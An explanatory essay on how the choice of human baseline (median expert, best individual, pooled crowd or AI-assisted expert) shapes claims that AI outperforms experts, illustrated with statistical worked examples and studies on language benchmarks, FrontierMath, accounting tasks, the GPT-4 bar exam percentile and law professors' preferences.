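# Which humans should AI be compared with? Choosing the comparator for claims that AI outperforms experts

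## What a claim that AI outperforms experts contains

AI companies and academic researchers regularly report that a system has matched or outperformed human experts in fields including law, medicine, programming and forecasting. The testers compare the AI's score with a comparator, also called a human baseline, which is a single figure summarizing how particular people performed under particular conditions. The testers choose the people, the conditions and the way to summarize the results, and these choices can determine whether the AI or the humans score higher.

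In an invented test, five experienced lawyers each answer twenty yes-or-no questions about whether a contract clause would hold up in court. They get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 right, and an AI gets 16. The AI beats the median expert, who got 14, by two questions and ties with the best. If the lawyers instead vote on each question, the majority's answer is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong. The lawyers made 30 mistakes in total. Suppose exactly three lawyers were wrong on each of two questions, and the other 24 mistakes were spread over the remaining eighteen questions, with one or two on each. The majority then gets 18 right and beats the AI's unchanged score of 16 by two.

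### The parts of the claim

To check a claim that AI outperforms experts, a reader needs to know what the task was, how the testers scored it, which system took the test, which people it was compared with, what conditions those people worked under and which summary figure represents their performance.

The AI system itself can be hard to specify, because a language model now usually comes with search, other tools and software that steers it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose its inner workings and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that the score then depends partly on the surrounding software. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can look the events up. At a minimum,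 they recommend giving the human participants the same tools.

The task and scoring rule can change a result just as much. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI's o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had also used an early version with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole drop. Even so, an expert score from one format is a poor baseline for an AI score from the other.

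"Expert" is the vaguest word in the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for how developers report safety tests on chemistry and biology, points out that it could cover people whose expertise has little to do with the threat in question. A doctorate in microbiology does not make someone good at growing a particular virus. The conditions experts work under also affect the comparison. They may work with reference works and search tools (open-book) or without them (closed-book), have two minutes per question or a day, and be offered a bonus for doing well or not. A tired specialist working from memory for a flat fee can perform well below her usual level at work, which makes her easier to outperform.

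### Four comparators

The summary figure is where the invented test changed its verdict. Four choices cover most published claims, and each suits a different practical question.

| Comparator | What it is | In the invented test | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | The expert in the middle of the tested group | 14 | Could the AI replace a typical worker? |
| Best individual | The highest-scoring single person in the tested group | 16 | Does the AI exceed the profession's best? |
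| Aggregated crowd | One answer made from many people's, by median, mean, majority vote or discussion | 18 | Does the AI exceed what an institution can do? |
| Assisted expert | An expert who may use an AI system during the task | Not measured | Does the AI add anything for people who already have AI? |

A client who walks into a law office typically gets a lawyer of roughly median skill, so the median is a sensible comparator for questions about whether AI could replace lawyers. The mean can differ from the median, though reports often use the two interchangeably. If the weakest lawyer had scored 2 instead of 12, the mean would have dropped from 14 to 12, while the median would have stayed at 14.

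The best individual is an inconsistent standard, because the best of five volunteers may be far from the best in the profession, and the top score tends to rise as testers recruit more people. Hospitals, courts and engineering firms seldom leave their hardest decisions to one person, and an AI that beats each member of a panel may still do worse than the panel's combined answer. Combining answers doesn't always help, though. If the lawyers' 30 mistakes had fallen three to a question, the majority would have been wrong on 10 questions, and their vote would have scored 10, lower than any individual lawyer.

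The lawyers' scores don't show how they would have done with the AI's answers in front of them. They might have caught its four errors, or changed correct answers to match the AI's wrong ones. For much professional work, experts with AI are becoming the comparison that matters, because many people no longer work without it. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) raised the point early, using the example of self-driving cars. It argues that comparing such a car with a person driving without any modern safety aids is not very informative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some. It leaves open whether the humans in a general benchmark should have AI tools, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task.

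### Whether the experts can see the errors

These comparisons are all between scores. People can also be compared with an AI by whether they can tell where it goes wrong, and a low-scoring group sometimes can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, named the idea epistemic efficiency on Arbital, a reference site covering mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its estimates' errors.

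Such an agent can still be wrong. In the text's example, a superintelligence estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its estimate will not be exact, but no human should expect to know in advance that it is 10% too high, because the superintelligence could have followed any reasoning that revealed the error and would already have corrected it. The share price of a large company is similar. It often turns out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way it will move over the next month.

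Let X be the AI's estimate, T the true value and G everything the group knows, including X. The AI is efficient relative to the group when E[T − X | G] = 0, meaning that, on the group's best judgement, the expected correction is zero. Suppose an AI estimates how long bridge repairs will take and has a smaller average error than any engineer in the department, but it tends to underestimate repairs to steel bridges. Engineers who have noticed this can lengthen those estimates and get more accurate ones than the AI's. So the AI outperforms the engineers without being efficient relative to them. It may well be efficient relative to the department's accountants, who see the same estimates but haven't noticed the problem.

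That is why the property must always be stated relative to a named group. A statement that "humans" cannot see an AI's errors has no clear meaning unless it specifies which humans, with what knowledge and how much time. The same is true for choices of action, which Arbital treats separately as instrumental efficiency. In chess, an ordinary player should assume that any odd-looking move by a modern program is a good one, while a grandmaster with hours to study the position might have grounds for doubt. An AI can also win at a high level without being efficient. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* allows for an AI that shocks human masters with the strength of its play but still makes some moves they can see are mistakes.

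People disagree about how much efficiency matters. A commenter on the original page objected that few arguments about advanced AI need such a strong assumption. The commenter argued that neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value changes in kind when the system becomes smarter than people in every way, although it does become harder for people to do anything useful. As a first step, the same commenter was willing to assume efficiency relative to "an average college graduate", which again names a group. The defence was that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than a given conclusion requires, but is still a basic idea with real precedents in markets and game-playing. The commenter's exception matters for comparisons with experts because a ranking of scores doesn't show whether experts still have anything to contribute. That also bears on whether they can check an AI's work,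 which is a different skill from doing the work.

### Percentiles and the word "superhuman"

The best-known attempt to define "expert level" numerically comes from Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind. They wanted a common scale for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at or above the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (originally called "Virtuoso") at or above the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The percentiles count only people who have the skill, so a test of English writing compares the AI with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

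This rule is good but hard to follow. The same paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw. That is a low bar, since most people cannot draw. The paper's own definition calls for a comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, and beating most people does not show that DALL-E 2 beat nine in ten illustrators. If the comparator can change within about a page in the paper that defines the scale, it will change in press releases too.

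Burnell and colleagues have since proposed a different reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A broad sample makes sense for their purpose, which is to find out whether a system has the general range of human mental abilities, such as attention, memory and reasoning. Applying their percentiles to professional work would be a serious mistake, because an AI can outscore 99% of a representative sample and still score below every practitioner in the sample if fewer than one adult in a hundred practises the profession.

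The top of the scale is the least settled part. Morris and colleagues require a system that beats everyone. On the Arbital scale, a superhuman AI always wins. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, distinguishes a weakly superhuman machine, which beats every human most of the time and most humans every time, from a strongly superhuman one, which beats every human by a significant margin. A system that wins nine games in ten against the world champion is superhuman on one of these definitions and not on another. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in the "Exceptional" class, below later programs such as Stockfish, so winning a match against the best living player was evidently not enough for the higher class. None of these definitions specifies how much time or money the AI may spend on its answer, though a result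 that costs a thousand times an expert's fee has a different practical meaning from one that costs pennies.

Nobody tests all humans, so in practice "superhuman" means beating the highest score in a sample, and Burnell and colleagues note that it is difficult to put a margin of error around a maximum. High percentiles are also hard to establish with small groups. With five lawyers, each person accounts for twenty percentage points, so no score on the invented test could establish that an AI is at the 99th percentile of the profession.

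### How researchers build human baselines

Language benchmarks led to many early claims that AI outperforms humans, but there were faults in how the human scores were obtained. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of natural language understanding (NLU), in which a system reads a passage and answers questions or draws inferences. The best systems beat the human score on six of the eight benchmarks it charted. On the public ranking for SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tasks, the human entry had fallen to eighth place. Those systems are long obsolete, but the same faults could occur in any test's human scores.

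On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, the systems answered every question but the humans answered only a sample. For one task, BoolQ, the sample was 100 questions, or about 3% of the total. Humans scored 89.0% on that task, and the best system in the comparison scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance in which questions were sampled.

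The human scores in the same ranking were also calculated differently from task to task. For a task on word meanings, the testers averaged individuals' scores. For most of the others, they took a majority vote, often among five workers, so the comparator was a small group rather than an individual. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and is unknown for some tasks. Some of the answer keys were also doubtful. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader would be marked wrong on this question, while a system trained on similar data may learn whatever quirk produced the key.

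Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that such factors held the humans back and helped the machines. That seems right for most of the factors they list, but majority voting will often have raised the human score, and on the word-meaning task the humans scored higher even without it, by 80.0 to 77.7. A stronger objection is that "superhuman" was a strange word for many of the language systems, which earned their reputation against crowdworkers (people doing short online tasks for hourly pay), whereas chess programs earned theirs against Kasparov.

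The problem persisted two years later. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and applied it to 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products. They judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between human and AI performance reliably. Readers therefore often cannot tell how much better or worse the AI systems in those studies were than people, or which people they were compared with, though this does not show that the systems were worse.

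Better reporting would fix part of this, and McCaslin and colleagues set out what it should contain. Under version 1 of their standard, a developer who cites a human baseline must at minimum report the number of participants, their qualifications, a suitable summary of their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. To get full marks, the developer must also report how participants were recruited and motivated, how long a typical question took them, and a measure of uncertainty. Their sample text shows why the uncertainty matters. In it, fifteen imaginary experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. An AI that scored 70% would be eight points above the experts' average but still inside the interval.

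The standard is more lenient about the summary figure. Its scoring guide requires a brief justification only if the human figure is neither the mean nor the same measure that the developer used for the AI. A report that gives the mean can therefore comply in full without saying how the best expert did or what the experts would have scored together. That is reasonable for a standard that governs reporting and leaves test design to others, but it leaves the reader with a figure that describes a typical expert, regardless of the headline claim.

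Developers fell short even by this measure when Reed and colleagues applied it to three detailed reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models but gave no expert scores, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published sources and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They disclose that the comparison is uneven on the virology test, where the experts worked in a harder format that required them to find every correct option, while Gemini had to find only one.

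## How the median, the best individual and the crowd set different bars

With a larger invented example than the five lawyers, we can calculate how far apart the median, the best individual and the crowd tend to be. Suppose the members of a profession take a test of 50 yes-or-no questions. Their percentage scores are normally distributed (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them score between 50 and 70. An AI averages 72 over many runs of the same test.

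The mean and median of a bell curve are the same, so the AI beats the median expert by 12 points. Its score is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, near the 88th percentile, so roughly one expert in nine would still beat it.

For a group of n experts, the expected top score is 60 + 10·m(n), where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since m(5) is 1.16 and m(21) is 1.89, the best of five experts should score about 71.6 and the best of 21 about 78.9. The AI, which scores 72, roughly ties with the best of five and loses to the best of 21 by seven points, although the AI and the profession are the same in both cases. Each expert has an 88.5% chance of scoring below 72, so the AI's chance of beating every expert falls from 54% with five experts to 8% with 21. A company can therefore improve its chance of announcing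 a win over every expert it tested by testing fewer of them.

### How much of a top score is luck

The top scorer is usually both skilled and lucky. If an expert has a 60% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, her score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Chance therefore accounts for nearly half of the variance in the example (the standard deviation squared, here 100), so we can assume that exactly half is noise and the other half reflects lasting differences in skill.

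If someone scores x on the first test, their expected score on a second, equally hard test is 60 + r(x − 60), where r is the share of the variance that comes from skill. The winner of the group of 21 first scored about 19 points above the mean. If r is one half, their expected retest score is 69.4, only about 9 points above the mean. The AI's score is lower than the winner's first score but higher than their expected second score.

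The top scorer is often not the most skilled member of the group. In this example, skill alone has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the most skilled of the 21 experts should average about 73.4 over many tests, slightly more than the AI. To test whether an AI exceeds the best person in a group, a tester could give the top few scorers a fresh test and report only the new scores. McCaslin and colleagues warn that small samples often make human baselines noisy. From one group of 21 experts to another, the top score would typically vary by about five points, compared with about two for the mean.

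Taking the highest of several AI scores adds a little luck to the figure, just as taking the highest of several people's scores does. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports only the highest score a model reached across its effort settings, which control how much computing the model spends on an answer.

### The best person and the best attempt

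Testers sometimes combine the best human attempt on each task into one baseline, as in TasteVal, a 2026 test of how well AI systems choose experiments. This composite may not match any real person's performance. In the invented test of five lawyers, at least two answered each question correctly, so a composite of their best answers would score 20 out of 20, while the best lawyer scored 16. The composite can show what is humanly possible on each task, but a client couldn't hire any one of the five and expect that score.

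*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which the AI training company Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, to complete four month-end tasks. They had to find the right figures in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The accountants scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each one in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

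The highest human accuracy was about 90%. That figure comes from a chart of results on the four tasks, so it may be one accountant's score on their best task, and the best accountant's average may well be lower. This doesn't change the result here, because Barton reports that the AI beat even the best accountant in the study, and no one can score higher than the AI's full marks. If the AI had averaged 80%, we would need to know the best accountant's average to tell which did better.

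The tasks are a better reason for caution. Their writers originally designed them to defeat AI models, with realistic but hard-to-spot requirements, and overlooking a single number could ruin a score. These writers expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so a result of 37% doesn't suggest an unusually weak group. The study also used simplified versions of the tasks. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that on the full benchmark, the leading model at launch met only 56.4% of the grading criteria on a typical attempt.

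Mercor, which told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, has a commercial interest in the subject. Its business of supplying experts and test material grows when AI developers take its benchmarks seriously. Barton nevertheless says that the results don't show that accountants are replaceable, because the tasks covered the skills AI is best at and left out work such as talking to clients.

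The accountants also worked alone, with no colleagues to ask. In many firms a second person reviews month-end figures, and a reviewer who caught one overlooked number might have kept a whole task from failing. Nobody measured how much better they would have done in pairs.

### What pooling can gain

To measure a group's combined performance, testers have to pool the experts' answers and score the result. Averaging the experts' individual scores gives the mean again, which is 60 in the running example however many experts take part.

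The simplest case is a numerical estimate, such as the cost of a bridge. Suppose each of n experts makes an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. (A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.) The variance of the summed errors has n terms of σ², one for each expert, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average's error:

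σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The term containing n shrinks as experts are added, while ρσ² stays the same. If one expert's typical error is 10, the average of 21 independent experts has a typical error of 2.2. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of that average is 7.2, and adding more experts could never bring it below 7.1. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the experts share, such as a habit of underestimating costs.

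The effective number of independent experts is the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as the group's. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the average of 21 experts is as accurate as the average of 1.9 independent ones. However large the group, its effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

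Pooling the judgments of even a few people can change the result of a comparison with AI. *TasteBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict which of two food products people will rate higher, and compares them with ordinary consumers rather than experts. The best model was right on 66.1% of pairs and the median consumer on 65.0%, a difference well inside the margin of error. Panels of three people reached 68.5% and panels of five reached 72.5%. The test's correct answer is the average rating of the other panel members, which gives a pool of similar people an advantage.

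The usual way to pool answers to yes-or-no questions is a majority vote. If five independent experts are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. In the running example, the average expert is right 60% of the time. A vote of five such experts would be right 68% of the time, a vote of nine 73%, and a vote of 21 about 83%. The AI, at 72%, would therefore lose to a vote of nine experts, even though it scores 12 points higher than the average expert.

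Those figures assume that the experts err independently and that all the questions are equally hard. Real tests contain some questions that nearly everyone gets right and others that nearly everyone gets wrong, and voting doesn't improve accuracy on either kind. When each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, voting lowers accuracy. If five independent people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

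A more generous rule counts a question as solved if anyone in the group got it right. Five experts who are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, would then score 99.8%. On yes-or-no questions the rule is uninformative, because two people who always disagree would score 100%. The score measures what a group could deliver only if the group can recognise the right answer once a member proposes it, for instance by checking a proof or running a program.

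| Comparator in the running example | Expected score | Result for the AI's 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 60 | 12 ahead |
| Best of 5 | 71.6 | about level |
| Best of 21 | 78.9 | 7 behind |
| Winner of the 21, on a retest | 69.4 | 3 ahead |
| Majority vote of 5 independent experts | 68 | 4 ahead |
| Majority vote of 21 independent experts | 83 | 11 behind |

### Fifteen experts worth fewer than two

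Members of the same profession have often read the same books and learned the same rules of thumb, so their errors are rarely independent. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, measured how much this matters in website design, using A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and records which does better, for example by selling more. Dooskin asked 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of running such tests, to pick the winners of 50 real tests from screenshots. Each version had won 25 times.

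The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. But they agreed with one another far more often than chance would produce, with a correlation of 0.54 between their votes. By the formula above, the 15 practitioners were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Adding more people like them would hardly have helped, because the maximum at that correlation is about 1.9.

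The formula uses the correlation between errors, but Dooskin measured the correlation between votes, which can be very different. Excellent experts agree with one another because they all see the right answer, and a calculation from their votes would wrongly count them as one person. The substitution is reasonable in this study because the participants scored at chance, so their agreement can't come from knowing the right answer. It must come from shared ideas about what makes a page work, and those ideas didn't predict what visitors did.

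The vote could have failed without the shared errors that Dooskin blames. Fifteen independent people who are each right 48.5% of the time would produce a majority that is right about 45% of the time, since voting can't create skill that the voters lack. So the study doesn't show how much shared errors reduce the accuracy of a skilled group. It is better evidence that agreement among experts is a poor guide to whether they are right. Its 50 questions are enough to show that the experts agreed, though they leave a wide margin of error around the experts' accuracy.

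The research comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests and benefits from a low human score, a conflict of interest that Dooskin acknowledges. The company's AI judges had the same weakness as the humans, since panels of 16 AI votes were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. Panels using different models also agreed with each other much more than with the real results.

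### When one member is clearly better

The pooling formula treats all the experts as equally good. If they aren't, a plain average can be worse than its best member. If two people's errors are independent, with variances a² and b², their average has variance (a² + b²)/4, which is lower than a² only if b² is less than 3a². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7a². A good estimator should therefore ignore a much worse colleague, provided they both know who is better.

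Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found this pattern among AI systems. They put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three, which exchanged short messages until they agreed on an answer. The groups estimated how many disks were in a jar, judged whether a research paper deserved acceptance, rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was and forecast football results. On all four tasks, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers. In the jar task, discussion reduced the squared error by about a sixth. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on the two tasks where the researchers tested them.

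On three of the four tasks, however, the best single model beat the mixed group. Google's model did so on the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's on the research papers. On the fourth task, suspicious behaviour, Anthropic's model was ahead by too little to rule out chance. So an AI that has beaten a crowd has not necessarily beaten everyone in it.

It is hard to know in advance who the best member will be. The Google model that was most accurate on the jar task was the least accurate of the three at spotting sabotage by an AI agent. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also identified each leader from the same answers they used to compare it with the group. This favours the leader, though the effect should be small with only three candidates. When an organisation can't tell who its best expert is, the pooled answer is often the best one available, which makes it a reasonable comparator even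 where some member would have done better alone.

### Forty mathematicians and one model

One mathematics contest supported three different conclusions about the same AI. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, invited about forty people to MIT to attempt questions from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. The participants, outstanding undergraduates and specialists with graduate training, worked in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could use the internet, but not generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium effort setting, made a single attempt at the same questions.

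o4-mini solved five questions (22%), while the average team solved 19%. The best team solved six (26%), and the eight teams together solved eight (35%), counting every question that at least one team solved. The model therefore beat the average team by less than one question, but lost to the best team by one and to the combined teams by three. Epoch AI's author thought that, with so few questions, the model and the average team were roughly level.

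There is a good argument for combining the teams' scores. The advanced questions covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four, so the average understates what a properly staffed team could do. But the combined score gives the humans eight attempts at each question, while the AI had one. As a compromise, the author put human performance on the contest somewhere between 20% and 30%.

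The eight teams never worked together or submitted a joint answer, so the 35% also isn't the score of a forty-person team. The organisers identified the correct answers by checking them against a key. If the teams had needed to agree on one answer, they might have chosen a wrong one on some questions, or they might have combined their ideas and solved problems that none of them had solved separately. A team playing to win also wasn't necessarily trying to solve as many problems as it could, because advanced problems earned two points and easier ones earned one, with a bonus for each field in which a team solved something.

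The author also tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark by weighting the results according to its mix of difficulty, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams combined. The author doubted this adjustment because the same method gave o4-mini about 37%, when its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. The contest also used questions from before a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. One or two faulty questions would be enough to change the order of the model and the best team.

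AI has since moved far beyond these scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose problems are harder than any in the contest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which could in principle help its models, but results for an earlier model show little sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it could not. The choice between the average team, the best team and all the teams together mattered when they were within three questions of the model, but it would matter for FrontierMath now only if human scores were very different.

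### Human tiers on a capability scale

The contest's 35% is also part of a more general comparison. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined AI models' results on many benchmarks to place the models on a single scale of capability. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds groups of humans to that scale as if each group were another model. Domain experts scored 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the paper's database, scored 2.81, between the experts and the committees.

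These numbers are less exact than they look. The committee tier rests on two scores. The first, 35% on FrontierMath, came from teams that were about half undergraduates and never acted as a committee. The second, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another, which doesn't measure how well they would answer together. The top-performer tier also rests on two scores, both 90%, one by the top player on GeoBench and the other by a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a set of hard competition problems. No committee in the data took either test, so the gap of about 1.6 between top performers and committees is very weak evidence on whether a brilliant individual beats a good team.

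The expert tier has slightly more evidence, with three scores. Two come from separate groups of specialists, who scored 81.2% and 69.7% on the same science test, GPQA Diamond. An AI that scored 75% would outperform one group but not the other.

The order of the tiers also depends on which benchmarks the scale includes. The researchers left out eight of the 38, mostly common-sense tests that are easy for people but were historically hard for AI models. With those included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because many of the average humans' scores came from the common-sense tests. The researchers discuss both this problem and the shortage of data, and call for more testing of small groups. They also projected that AI would reach the top-performer tier around October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028. That range is much too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty in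 the human figure, which is based on two scores.

### One AI run or many

Comparing eight human teams with one run of o4-mini was uneven, and AI developers can easily run a model eight times. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, 43% in at least one of eight runs and 46% in at least one of 32. Doubling the number of runs from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, while doubling it from 16 to 32 added only 1.5.

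If GPT-5's runs had been independent and the problems equally hard, eight runs would together have solved about 94% of them. The same calculation for the eight human teams gives about 81%, but they solved only 35%. Some problems were too hard for all the attempts. Combining attempts nearly doubled the teams' score and raised GPT-5's by about half. This hints that eight groups of people are more varied than eight runs of one model, but the evidence is weak because the teams answered a different set of questions and had different specialities.

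Using different models helped less than one might expect. Together, all the runs Epoch AI had collected solved 165 problems (57%), and 140 of those were solved in at least two of the six batches of runs. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the collection that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other system did.

The fairest comparison applies the same rule to both sides and states the cost. If testers count a problem as solved when any of eight teams solved it, they should also count the AI's best result from several runs. If they combine the experts' answers by vote, they should combine the answers from several AI runs the same way. Comparing a single AI run with a pooled human answer still helps someone who plans to ask the AI once instead of convening a panel, but it doesn't show what the AI could do with the panel's budget.

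Taking the best of many AI runs is most defensible where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and required each proof or disproof to pass an automatic proof checker. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them with one attempt at each, for roughly $20,000 in total. Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets and different settings, it resolved five, for a total of more than $220,000. The cost per solved problem was therefore about $10,000 in the single-attempt test and at least $44,000 across all attempts. All five results were usable because the checker showed which attempts had succeeded. Many of the extra attempts went to problems that remained unsolved, including 172 attempts on 56 conjectures.

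## Law: who counts as the expert, and who marks the answers

Anyone who tests a legal AI has to choose which lawyers to compare it with. They also have to find someone, usually another lawyer, to decide whose answers are right, because law has no equivalent of an automatic proof checker.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Its total of 298 was 28 points above the most common pass mark of 270.

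The percentile was harder to justify, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez found no source for the figure in OpenAI's technical report. The researchers who had run the simulated exam cited only a percentile chart from a recent exam, in a footnote to a draft paper. The best-known charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers.

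Martínez compared the same score with three other groups. On the Illinois chart for July, it was near the 68th percentile. About 23% of July takers nationally are repeating the exam, so he next estimated the scores of first-timers alone. He assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the published first-timer average for the multiple-choice half, and inferred its spread from New York's pass rate. He then removed everyone below 270, leaving only those who could go on to become lawyers.

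| Compared with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, mostly repeaters | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| All July takers | about 68 | about 86 | about 48 |
| First-time takers | about 62 | about 79 | about 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | about 45 | about 69 | about 15 |

Every row compares the same GPT-4 answers with a different reference population. Among those who passed, Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile overall, but his results section puts it at the 45th. The 45th looks right, because on his assumptions about 30% of first-timers score below 270, and excluding them turns the 62nd percentile into roughly the 45th.

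GPT-4's percentile falls most on the written half because Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on it, and GPT-4's 140 is only just above that line. The true percentile is probably somewhat higher than 15, because the pass mark applies to the total score and some people pass with a weak written half and a strong multiple-choice half. However, Martínez could reproduce the multiple-choice score but found several problems with how the researchers had graded the written answers, so the 140 is uncertain.

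VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected his conclusion. In a talk covered by Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez said that first-time takers are the best general comparison, and that people who passed are the best one if the claim is about lawyers. That seems right, though people who have just passed the bar are beginners. The exam also tests general principles instead of the law of any particular state, so even the last row is weak evidence about lawyers with ten years in practice.

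### Sixteen professors answering in three minutes

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, used more senior experts. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, all teaching contract law from the same casebook, wrote questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers picked 40, and each professor answered ten that colleagues had written. Two Google AI systems answered all 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked without outside materials, and NotebookLM could draw on the casebook.

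The professors then read pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 choices, some between two AI answers. When they chose between an AI answer and a professor's, they preferred the AI's about 75% of the time.

The researchers told the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to do their best to avoid research. When the professors wrote sample answers earlier, the researchers suggested they imagine a long line of students at the door and an important faculty meeting to get to. These conditions are realistic for a question after class, but they are close to the least favourable under which a law professor ever gives an opinion. The study can't show how the AI would compare with a professor who had an afternoon to research the answer. Access to the casebook doesn't explain the AI's lead, because Gemini did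 slightly better without the book than NotebookLM did with it.

The 75% is an average across the professors. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their contests with the AI systems, so the best professor did about as well as the AI. In a ranking that pooled all the comparisons, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, but the gap between Gemini and the professor could have been due to chance. The professors who took part may also have been stronger than usual. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors participated, and 38% of those 16 taught at the 14 highest-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of everyone invited.

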